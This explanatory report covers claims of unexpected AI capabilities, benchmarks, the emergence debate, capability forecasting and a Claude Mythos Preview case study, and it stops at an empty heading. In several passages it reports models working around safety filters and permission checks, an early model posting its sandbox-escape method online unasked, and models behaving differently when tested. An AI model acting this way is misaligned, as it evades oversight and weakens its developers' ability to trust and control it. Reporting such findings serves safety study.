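# Claims of unexpected AI capabilities: their effect on company safety commitments and public trust

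## How AI companies test, describe and release new models

A surprise claim is a public statement that an artificial intelligence model can do something its developer did not expect. AI companies make such claims about their own products, and journalists, researchers and legislators repeat, inflate or dispute them. The claims matter because companies and governments base release decisions partly on what tests show a model can do, and because developers learn much of that only once the model exists. To judge a surprise claim, readers need to know something about how companies build models, who tests them and what the companies publish about the results.

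### Training

The models in this report are large neural networks, which are mathematical functions with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. These numbers start out random. In pre-training, developers feed the network an enormous body of text, images or other data and set it a simple task, which for a language model is to predict the next word. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right answer slightly more likely. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

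Post-training turns the resulting base model into something people can use. Developers train it further on chosen examples, reward answers that human raters prefer, and reward correct solutions in areas such as mathematics and code, where a computer can check them. They alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Then they connect the model to a chat interface, filters that block harmful requests, and often tools that let it browse the web, keep notes and carry out long tasks as an "agent".

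No programmer in this sequence writes down how to translate a sentence or find a bug. As a result, what a new model can do is "discovered, not designed", in the words of CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University. Developers do aim at particular abilities in post-training, and a company that rewards a model for thousands of correct programs expects it to become a better programmer. But the company cannot tell from the weights how much better the model has become, or what else it has learned. Scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's average prediction error to its size, data and computing power, forecast that average well but any single skill much less accurately.

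A model's abilities can go unnoticed long after training. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, points out that entire areas of competence may stay unknown until someone happens to ask for them. One of its examples is AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3 model. Players found inputs that got the game to discuss any topic, so a product with one apparent purpose gave access to everything GPT-3 could do. The wording of a prompt matters too. CSET notes that telling a trained model to "think step by step" can make it much better at mathematics. Researchers use the term *elicitation* for bringing out a model's full ability, whether through prompts, tools, further training or more computing time. They use *capability* to mean what a model can do when someone prompts and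 equips it well, which may be much more than it does by default.

### Benchmarks and other tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets testers compare models. ExploitBench, for instance, measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported a score of 100% on that benchmark, against 78.5% for its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. Testers call a benchmark like this saturated, because a more capable successor could not score higher and the benchmark can no longer measure progress at the top of the field.

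Scores also mislead when a model has trained on the test questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 at first stated that the company had trained the model only on the public training portion of ARC-AGI-1, a collection of visual puzzles. On November 24, 2025, Anthropic corrected the card to say that the training data had included a reshuffled mix of the public training and public test puzzles. The company also replaced the published figure with scores from a semi-private set of puzzles on which it had not trained the model. The error was minor, but it matters here because whether an ability is unexpected depends on what the developer trained for, and outsiders seldom know that unless the company tells them.

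Testers also use slower methods to check for dangerous abilities. In red-teaming, people or automated systems look for ways to misuse a model or break its safeguards. Controlled trials compare people who have a model's help with people who do not. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran one in which groups with and without a language model spent hundreds of hours devising plans for biological attacks. The models of the time did not seem to help. CSET notes that it took almost a year after GPT-4's release to develop and carry out trials of this kind. By comparison, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 ten weeks after it published the system card for Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026.

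Two honest reports on the same model can look quite different if the tests used different settings. In an August 2026 update on its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI explained that it measures capabilities at maximum reasoning effort to find an upper bound. It said it measures conduct, such as how the models handle forbidden content, at the lowest setting it offers because most people use the models that way.

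All these methods are better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one, because a model that fails to write a working attack, for example, may only have lacked the right prompt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a newer problem in which models increasingly recognize when they are being tested and behave differently than they do in ordinary use.

### From training to release

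Companies start testing models before training finishes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes "snapshots" taken at various points in training, and a "helpful-only" version without any safeguards. Testers who want to measure ability prefer a model that does not refuse, because a refusal reveals little about what the model could have answered.

A company's staff usually use a new model before the public can. Outsiders learn little about this internal deployment, though it can reveal things that planned tests miss. When Anthropic monitored its own use of Mythos 5.1, it found that in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, the model worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks to finish a user's task. This finding concerns the model's tendencies, but staff can also discover a new ability by accident in the same way.

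The formal pre-deployment evaluation happens at the same time. For Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it covered seven areas, including cyberattack skills, the thresholds in Anthropic's safety policy, and alignment (whether the model acts as its developers and users intend). Anthropic ran most of these tests itself and brought in outside testers for others. One was METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. Its findings agreed with Anthropic's view that the model posed a low risk in automating AI research.

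The value of an outside test depends heavily on the tester's access to the model. OpenAI switched off its biological content filters when the biosecurity group SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* could therefore describe the model's underlying ability. The release candidate beat every model the group had previously tested on three of its four knowledge benchmarks. In independent tests of Claude Fable 5, the model refused some prompts and Anthropic's software passed others to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Some evaluators also withheld their private questions because Anthropic required all users to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. Tests like these measure the product that customers get, so they can hardly confirm or refute what a company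 says about the underlying model, especially in cybersecurity and biology, where the filters are strictest.

The company reports its results in a system card, a document it publishes with the model. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. It outlines the training data, gives test results by area, lists known faults and explains how the company judged the risks. System cards are the most detailed public source on what a new model can do, and for many of the results they are the only one. However, the developer writes them and chooses most of what they include.

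A company can open a new model to everyone, start with a small group, or publish the weights for anyone to download, which it cannot undo. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited set of trusted organizations on June 26, 2026. In the system card for the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI said that after the general release it would continue to reserve the most sensitive cybersecurity and biological abilities for trusted defenders, and would keep testing during deployment. Anthropic sells one model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is the version with strong safeguards for all users, while organizations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply for Mythos. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, notes that earlier Fable and Mythos models were temporarily withdrawn after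 government directives.

### The people around the developers

Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind know the most about their models because they have access to the training data, the unfiltered versions and the failed experiments. Third-party evaluators such as METR and SecureBio see only what a developer agrees to show them. Governments have also set up technical bodies. The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models and houses the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report. Legislators have begun to make voluntary practices mandatory. The European Union's AI Act and California's law SB 53 both require companies to share some information about the risks of their models.

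Most other people learn about a new capability from the news, and sometimes the company arranges the coverage. In December 2025, OpenAI told Axios before other outlets that its model could do a new kind of laboratory work, and Axios reported this in *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025). Specialist commentators explain some of the system card detail that headlines leave out. For example, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through Anthropic's November 2026 card section by section, including METR's contribution. The general public doesn't have the access needed to check such claims, and most people don't have the time.

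### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a developer that commits to stronger security, limits on deployment and real-time monitoring if a model can meaningfully help novices make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The level of ability that triggers such measures is called a capability threshold. OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra met the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its framework and said that the model's skills called for stronger safeguards. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that a threshold had been crossed. However, a framework can only set thresholds for abilities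 that someone has thought of beforehand.

### Where surprise claims appear

Many statements about new abilities claim capability without claiming surprise. In its launch post for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic credits the models with solving two open problems in black hole physics during testing before release. This would become a surprise claim if the company added that it had not expected the result. That addition would change the claim's implications, because it would concern the developer's foresight as well as the models' skill.

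Such additions appear in launch posts, system cards, interviews, legislative testimony and policy documents, and they tend to be repeated without their original conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that new capabilities "sometimes emerge unpredictably". The American television program *60 Minutes* told viewers that some AI systems were teaching themselves skills nobody expected, although CSET points out that self-teaching was never part of any scientific definition of the phenomenon. The science committee of the US House of Representatives, by contrast, wrote that statistical analysis had "debunked" an influential paper on sudden new abilities. CSET is more cautious than either the program or the committee, holding that developers sometimes fail to predict an ability but that there is nothing magical about it.

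Ganguli and colleagues reported how well versions of GPT-3 of different sizes could add three-digit numbers. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters were right less than 1% of the time, the version with 13 billion was right 8% of the time, and the largest, with 175 billion, reached 80%. A developer who had seen only the small versions would have had little reason to expect this, and might truthfully have announced that the new model could add and that nobody had foreseen it. Because addition poses little risk, the company might let the model check invoices, or test it on longer sums first. If the unexpected ability were finding exploitable software flaws, the same announcement could lead the company to hold the model back or restrict it to vetted users. The ability could also put the model over a threshold in the company's safety framework and give legislators an argument for compulsory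 testing.

Claims of unexpected capabilities can strengthen the case for testing models before release, but they can also weaken it. If nobody can forecast what a model will be able to do, testing is the only way to find out. Yet testers look for what they have thought of, so a clean result is less reassuring when a model is less predictable. It is also hard to know when to believe such a claim, because the company making it usually holds most of the evidence and has a product to sell.

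## What makes a capability unexpected, and how far capabilities can be forecast

A company that calls a new ability unexpected may mean any of four things. It may not have trained the model for the task. Smaller models may have failed at the task completely, so the ability seemed to appear suddenly in a larger one. The model may have beaten a written forecast. Or it may have had the ability for months before anyone found the prompt or tool that brought it out. A capability can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

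### Four meanings of "unexpected"

In the weakest sense, an ability is unexpected if the developer did not deliberately train for it. Much of what early language models could do was unexpected in this sense because, as Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) point out in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, pre-training did not explicitly include the tasks that people later gave them. In a harmless example, Ganguli and colleagues asked general-purpose language models to act as recommendation systems, like those online shops use. The models had seen hardly any explicit training data for this task, but larger models did it better. The researchers called this surprising, although the improvement was smooth and they had chosen the experiment to illustrate this.

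An ability can appear abruptly even when developers train for it. Wei and colleagues call an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes an experiment in which Gu and colleagues mixed synthetic biographies into ordinary web text to teach models the facts in them. When the biographies made up less than a critical share of the mixture, the models memorized almost nothing, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. The researchers found a similar threshold for model size.

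An ability can also be unexpected because it exceeds a forecast. In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on several benchmarks. They expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, to be about 13% by the middle of 2022, but Google's Minerva model reached 50%. Google had trained Minerva on mathematical text for this kind of task, and its scores rose steadily across three model sizes. A score is an above-trend result when it exceeds a forecast line fitted to earlier models' scores by more than the margin of error.

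Finally, people may discover an ability late because they had not yet found the right way to elicit it. Wei and colleagues describe a team that fine-tuned models on tasks phrased as instructions. The training made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer perform worse, and it helped only at around 100 billion. Shortly afterwards, another team got the same behavior from smaller models with a different architecture. The first team had wanted this ability and trained for it, but had not found a method that worked in smaller models.

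Some abilities are unexpected in more than one way. Wei and colleagues list step-by-step reasoning without worked examples as an emergent ability of the largest GPT-3 model. Nobody had trained the model for it, smaller versions lacked it, and researchers didn't report it until 2022, two years after OpenAI described GPT-3.

Surprising behavior is different from surprising capability. If a model deceives its testers, the deception mainly reveals what the model tends to do. Berti and colleagues report that a little contaminated data, or fine-tuning on a narrow task, can make a model misbehave across many unrelated subjects. Such a model could probably have produced the same harmful text before that training if someone had prompted it to, but the training made it do so more readily. Deception can also reveal a new capability, for instance if nobody knew that the model could keep a false story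 consistent over a long task. But a company that reports "unexpected deception" has not necessarily shown that the model is more capable than it thought. The remedy may also differ, because better training might make the deception rarer without removing the ability.

### Predictable averages, unpredictable skills

The argument that capabilities are unpredictable starts from the success of scaling laws in forecasting a model's average prediction error, called the loss. The loss is higher when the model gives less probability to the tokens (words or parts of words) that actually come next in a large body of text. Ganguli and colleagues show that as parameters, data and computing power increase, the loss falls along a power law, which appears as a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes over several orders of magnitude. They compare these three inputs to the ingredients of a chemical reaction,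 in which a shortage of one limits what the others can achieve. This regularity makes a very expensive training run a safer investment.

But the average covers many kinds of text, and any one skill affects only a small part of it. A model can go from failing at long addition to doing it competently while its overall loss barely changes. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than conditions on a particular day. Besides the GPT-3 addition results, they cite the scores of Gopher, a DeepMind model, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Versions of Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, when guessing would yield 25%. The version with 280 billion scored 60%. In a family of Google models that write computer programs, the share of problems solved rose from 6% to 13% when the size roughly doubled from 68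 billion to 138 billion parameters, after hardly rising over the previous hundredfold increase in size. The researchers warned that harmful abilities might appear in the same way, and that studies of small models could miss them.

Wei and colleagues collected many more cases, 137 by Berti and colleagues' count. In these cases, the jump came at different sizes in different model families. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 rose above chance at 13 billion parameters and Google's LaMDA at 68 billion. On MMLU, GPT-3 did so at 175 billion and DeepMind's Chinchilla, which was trained on more data for its size, at 70 billion. Someone who had seen an ability emerge in one family would still have had trouble predicting when it would emerge in the next. Wei and colleagues caution that the threshold for an ability is not fixed, since better training data may lower it.

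They also describe a case in which even GPT-3's developers mistook a lack of scale for a possible design flaw. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one example, the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance. Its developers suggested that the architecture or training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google later built PaLM, a much larger model without that change, and it scored above chance.

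### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, accept that loss falls smoothly as models grow and examine how a test converts that loss into a score. They model the chance p that a model with N parameters gets a single token right as p = exp(−(N/c)^α), where c is a positive constant and α a negative one. As N grows, p rises gradually toward 1. If a test gives credit only when all L tokens of an answer are right, the expected score is p^L.

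Suppose an answer is ten tokens long. Four models of increasing size might then compare as follows.

| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |

When a researcher marks only whole answers as right or wrong, a steady fall in the number of wrong tokens looks like a jump from failing the task to usually succeeding. Longer answers make the effect more extreme. For a 50-token answer, raising the accuracy per token from 95% to 99% raises the chance of getting the whole answer right from 8% to 61%.

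Small tests make abilities seem to appear even more suddenly. A model with a 3% chance of answering each question correctly will get none right on a 20-question test more than half the time, and the researcher may record the ability as absent. Schaeffer and colleagues' calculation assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. They concede that this is false, since one mistake in a sum often leads to another, but they find that the resulting curves look much like the published ones.

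They tested the idea on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly rather than jumping. When they kept the strict scoring but added many more questions, even the small models beat chance. They then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that was the source of many claims of emergence. Over 92% of the claimed cases used one of two scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives full credit if the model ranks the correct option first and none otherwise. For LaMDA, they replaced the second rule with the Brier score, which takes account of how much probability the model places on the right option, and the jumps disappeared. They also produced "emergent abilities" in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports, just by choosing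 a strict enough metric.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, they found the loss on the correct answers was already improving in small models whose scores stayed near chance. They thought strict scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where a model only has to pick a label. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this objection in their analysis of multiple-choice scoring, where a small shift in probability from one option to another can turn a wrong answer into a right one.

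### What the objection leaves open

An article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI presented these results under the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable", which is a stronger claim than the experiments support. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored existing models. To forecast an ability, they would have had to choose the task in advance, measure the token probabilities in small models, and extend the curve to a model that had not yet been trained. Wei and colleagues likewise noted that their own loss measurements did not let them predict the scale at which an ability would emerge. Small errors in the forecast token probability also cause large errors in the predicted score. In the ten-token example, a forecaster who expects a probability of 0.90 per token will predict a score of 35%, but if the actual probability is 0.95, the score will be 60%.

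For some harms, the all-or-nothing score is more relevant than the smoother metric, and it does rise steeply. A program for breaking into a computer, for example, may need every step to work, so an attacker gains little from one with nine correct steps out of ten. Berti and colleagues make a related criticism using the sum 4237 + 5487, which equals 9724. A model that answers 2724 has made one small error by the token count, but its answer is off by 7,000.

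Some jumps also remain when scoring gives partial credit or uses a continuous scale. Wei and colleagues found sharp rises under partial-credit metrics in modular arithmetic, questions about chemical elements, French-to-English translation and the transcription of phonetic symbols. Berti and colleagues cite two more studies with similar results. Du and colleagues tested models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on two exam benchmarks and still saw jumps after switching to continuous scores. In Gu and colleagues' biography experiment, the thresholds appeared in the loss itself. Berti and colleagues also dispute the cutoff in Schaeffer and colleagues' survey of BIG-Bench, which looked for "emergence scores" above 100. Four models that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get only 8.5 on that scale, although most people would call the rise from 20% to 90% a leap.

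A study by Zhao and colleagues (2026), which Berti and colleagues describe, may explain why both sides have good data. Training starts from random numbers, so two runs with identical settings can end differently. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 to 250 small models at each size on counting and addition. Near the critical size, the runs split into those that learned the task and those that failed. The probability of success rose smoothly with size, while any single run looked like a sudden success or a failure. The researchers saw the same split when they partly reset two small Qwen models and continued their training 80 times, and it persisted under a continuous score. These models are tiny by current standards. If the result holds for large ones, even a perfect theory of scaling would give a developer only the odds that an ability appears, and a company that can afford one full-size training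 run would not know the outcome in advance.

Sun and Wang (2025) reached a conclusion closer to that of Schaeffer and colleagues. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang analyzed 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones and found no sharp transitions. This could be partly because they pooled many model families. If one family jumps at 13 billion parameters and another at 68 billion, the average over all of them will look gradual. The smooth curves were still not especially predictable. Above a certain size, gains became erratic, and scores fell on three of the harder benchmarks.

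*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested, and *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes that Schaeffer and colleagues themselves allowed for some genuine discontinuities. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, whose argument Berti and colleagues largely adopt, think that score curves cannot settle the question. They would call an ability emergent only if researchers can identify a new mechanism inside the network that explains it. In their view, without such a mechanism the word describes little more than the observer's surprise. That standard makes sense for a theory of neural networks, but a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether anyone could have predicted what the model can do.

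### Forecasts of particular abilities

The best-known successful forecast of a capability was reported in 2023, in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI registered predictions of its score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, based on models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. The company set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the group it plotted and almost as accurate for most of the others, although GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

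This result shows that forecasting a specific skill is possible. But the method needs small models that solve a problem at least occasionally, so that there is a success rate to extrapolate. It therefore could not cover the hardest problems, on which a new ability would be most surprising. According to the same report, some other abilities remained hard to predict.

Later methods are designed to detect some ability in models that appear to fail. PassUntil, one of the methods Berti and colleagues list, samples answers from a small model until one is correct, which can reveal success rates far too low for an ordinary test to detect. Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, trained small models further on the task in question. This made the ability appear at a smaller scale, and they used the size of the shift to estimate the scale at which it would appear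 without the extra training. In some cases they could tell whether a model trained with up to four times the computing power would have the ability. This is useful, but the range is short. According to Wei and colleagues' figures, the version of GPT-3 that could usually add three-digit numbers was trained with about 13 times as much computing power as the next smaller version, which usually failed.

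Other researchers predict the loss from computing power and then predict the ability from the loss. Du and colleagues' results offer some support for this approach. In their models, pre-training loss was a strong guide to performance on twelve tasks, often regardless of model size. On several of these tasks, scores stayed near chance until the loss fell below a particular value. Researchers can watch for that value in the next model, but only after they have seen a model cross it. Berti and colleagues also cite work by Elhady and colleagues in which two models with matching average prediction error had dramatically different abilities. The relationship between loss and ability can fail to hold when the test material differs from the training data.

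Another approach predicts a model's score on one test from its scores on many others. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, compares ways of inferring a few underlying capabilities from a large table of benchmark results. In earlier methods, the main "capability" often reflected little more than the size of the model. Kearns's method treats size and measurement error separately, and it more accurately predicted scores on tests that were not used to fit it. These predictions still concern existing tests, so a forecaster could not use them for a skill that nobody has thought to measure.

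### Measuring surprise in months

General progress can be forecast further ahead. The best-documented tool for this is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. It combines scores from 41 benchmarks into a single scale, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which Google DeepMind funded and helped write, describes the underlying method.

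The method borrows from educational testing, where examiners want to compare students who sat different exams. It assigns each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, which reflects how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))), an S-shaped curve, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The method finds the values that best fit all the known scores. Two models can be compared even if they were run on different benchmarks, provided that enough other models link those benchmarks.

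In an example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, two benchmarks are equally difficult but have different slopes. If a model's index rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a steep one. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places everything else relative to them. The calculation does not use release dates or computing power, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

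Epoch AI reported, using data from September 1, 2026, that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came out in September 2024. That is about 1.2 points a month, so dividing a model's distance from the trend line by 1.2 gives its lead or lag in months. For example, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 when it came out on April 23, 2026, 1.6 points above the trend line's 160.1, which put it a little more than a month ahead.

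Whether a gap like that is surprising depends on the uncertainty in both the score and the forecast. The 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro's score runs from 159.0 to 164.9, which includes the trend line. Epoch AI also calculates a range for the next record-setting model's score, based on how far earlier ones fell from the line. For that date, the top of the 90% range was 164.8, and a model would have needed to be about four months ahead of the trend to exceed it. This test favors the method, because the line was fitted to scores that included GPT-5.5 Pro's.

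Ho and colleagues ran a fairer test by pretending that it was September 2024, a date they chose as close to a worst case, and extending the trend from there. The extrapolation slightly underestimated the following year's progress, probably because reasoning models had just arrived. With Epoch AI's newer data, the error can look larger. The line through the earlier, non-reasoning models rises by only 6 points a year and would reach about 138 in August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 150. The forecaster's choice of earlier models therefore strongly affects how far ahead of expectations a new model seems to be.

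The baseline has also shifted as Epoch AI has revised its analysis. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dated a 90% acceleration to April 2024. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) instead fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier data, checked each against later results, mainly over the following six months, and got the best results from separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. Three of its four measures of progress showed an acceleration. Those three concentrate on mathematics and programming, which companies have deliberately targeted and where a computer can check the answers. The fourth, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Several accelerating curves fit about equally well, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

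Forecasters can also detect an acceleration that hasn't happened. Ho and colleagues simulated AI progress at a constant rate and applied their method for detecting a sudden doubling of speed. It raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average and 54% under the worst conditions. They recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate. A single above-trend model is even weaker evidence of acceleration, because its score might be an outlier.

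### Why saturated benchmarks blur the measurement

When the best models score near the maximum on a benchmark, small errors in their scores cause larger errors in the capability estimate, because the S-shaped curve flattens there. In the ARC-AGI example, the difficulty is 145.4 and the slope is 0.21. For a model at 150, one more index point raises the expected score by about 4 percentage points, so an error of one percentage point in the measured score shifts the estimate by about a quarter of an index point, or a week of progress at the current rate. A model at 165 already has an expected score of 98%, and one more index point adds only a third of a percentage point. The same error then shifts the estimate by 3 index points, or about two and a half months of progress.

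Scores vary less near the ceiling, and Epoch AI's model allows for this, but by its formula the uncertainty from this one benchmark would still be about three and a half times as large at 165 as at 150. Adding harder benchmarks helps, but at first nearly every model fails them, so the results fall on the flat bottom of the curve. Ho and colleagues suspect that this has led them to overestimate the difficulty of the newest tests.

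The published intervals are wider for higher-scoring models. GPT-5.1 scores 149.6, with a 90% interval spanning 2.3 points. Claude Fable 5, which had the highest score in the September 2026 data at 162.5, has an interval spanning 6.4 points, equivalent to more than five months of progress. Saturation is probably not the only cause. GPT-5.1 scores close to one of the two models whose scores Epoch AI fixes, and uncertainty grows with distance from those fixed scores. The index is least precise for the newest and strongest models, the same models that companies say have surprised them.

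Converting points to months doesn't guarantee that every point represents the same amount of improvement, either. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no unit like the degree Celsius, which represents the same amount of change anywhere on its scale. If that is right, "four months ahead" describes a model's place in a sequence of releases but gives little indication of how much more it can do.

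An index of general capability is also an average, so it has the same problem that Ganguli and colleagues described. A model can match the general trend exactly and still be unexpectedly good at a particular task, such as finding security flaws. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a software engineering test than their overall capability predicted, and worse on a test that involves images. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics.

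### Which kinds of unpredictability the evidence supports

The evidence suggests that AI progress is partly predictable. Developers forecast average loss accurately, and extending a straight line through past index scores has given a reasonable estimate of overall capability a year ahead. The straight-line method failed most clearly when companies changed how they trained their models, and the companies knew about that change before outside forecasters did.

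Claims about particular abilities are much better founded. OpenAI's coding forecast shows that a developer can sometimes predict a skill if it has a good test and smaller models that occasionally succeed. Without those, it usually cannot predict when the skill will arrive or how strong it will be. This holds even if Schaeffer and colleagues are right about most of the published jumps, because people can also fail to forecast a gradual improvement, as they did with Minerva's. Whether some abilities are emergent in a deeper sense matters less for safety decisions than the attention it has received suggests.

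The fact that a company did not train a model for an ability is weak evidence that the ability was unpredictable, because developers have seen many skills appear without special training and may well expect more. A company's claim that a model exceeded expectations is stronger if the company can produce the forecast, with its date and margin of error. Abilities discovered late are the hardest surprises to rule out, because every forecasting method described here starts from an existing test.

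## Claude Mythos Preview: a claim of unexpected capability and how it was checked

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not offer the model to the public, largely because it was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The company also said it had not specifically trained the model to do this. Outsiders have since tested the claim in several ways, and their results support some parts of it much better than others.

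The claim covers two skills, finding vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use) and developing exploits (working attacks that use those flaws). A vulnerability that the software's makers don't yet know about is called a zero-day. An attacker needs both skills, while a defender can do a great deal just by finding vulnerabilities.

### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic wrote in its launch post, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". It said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days within a few weeks, nearly all of them without human steering. Many were critical, and they included some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software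 that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching it. The software's makers had already fixed the flaws that Anthropic described. For many others, the company published cryptographic hashes of the details, digital fingerprints that would later let anyone confirm that it had known them in April.

The launch post attributes these skills to the model's strength in coding and reasoning. In a companion post, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, wrote that Anthropic "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities", as quoted in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a professional security tester. The team said the capabilities emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

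This claim is narrower than it may seem. Anthropic did train the model to write and understand programs, and a model that understands programs better should be better at spotting mistakes in them. Anthropic also doesn't say in the quoted sentence that it failed to foresee the result.

In the system card, Anthropic reported a "striking leap" in cyber capabilities over its earlier models. Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges Anthropic ran from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, on every attempt. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real software, it scored 83%, against 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model until then. The largest difference was in exploits for the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had produced a working one only twice in several hundred attempts. In a formal test of the same task with 250 attempts, Mythos Preview did far better than the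 two older models in the comparison. Almost all its successes relied on the same two bugs, but it still did better than the older models when Anthropic removed them. The test environment also lacked some of the browser's usual defenses.

The card uses the word "surprise" for the model's conduct rather than its capabilities. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to escape from a sealed-off computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model did so, which was evidence of its capability. It then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked, which was evidence of how it tended to behave. Anthropic admitted that it had not known how risky the early versions were when it first let employees use them.

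### From internal use to Project Glasswing

Early signs during training suggested that the model would have very strong general abilities, so Anthropic for the first time spent 24 hours checking a model's alignment before making it widely available to its own staff. Internal use began on February 24, six weeks before the announcement, and a small group of outside organizations also tried the model in that period. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that Logan Graham, the head of the red team, called their feedback "overwhelmingly clear" and said that the company then decided on a restricted launch.

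Graham also told Axios that Anthropic had never formally planned to make this version generally available, so the company did not cancel a scheduled release. Headlines about a company holding back its model were still accurate, because the system card gives the jump in capabilities as the reason for not making it generally available. A footnote adds that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold the model.

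Instead, Anthropic gave selected organizations access through Project Glasswing. Its eleven outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software could use the model to check their own and open-source code. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It wanted defenders to find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Graham expected other companies to release one within 6 to 18 months.

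### Anthropic's own trend measure

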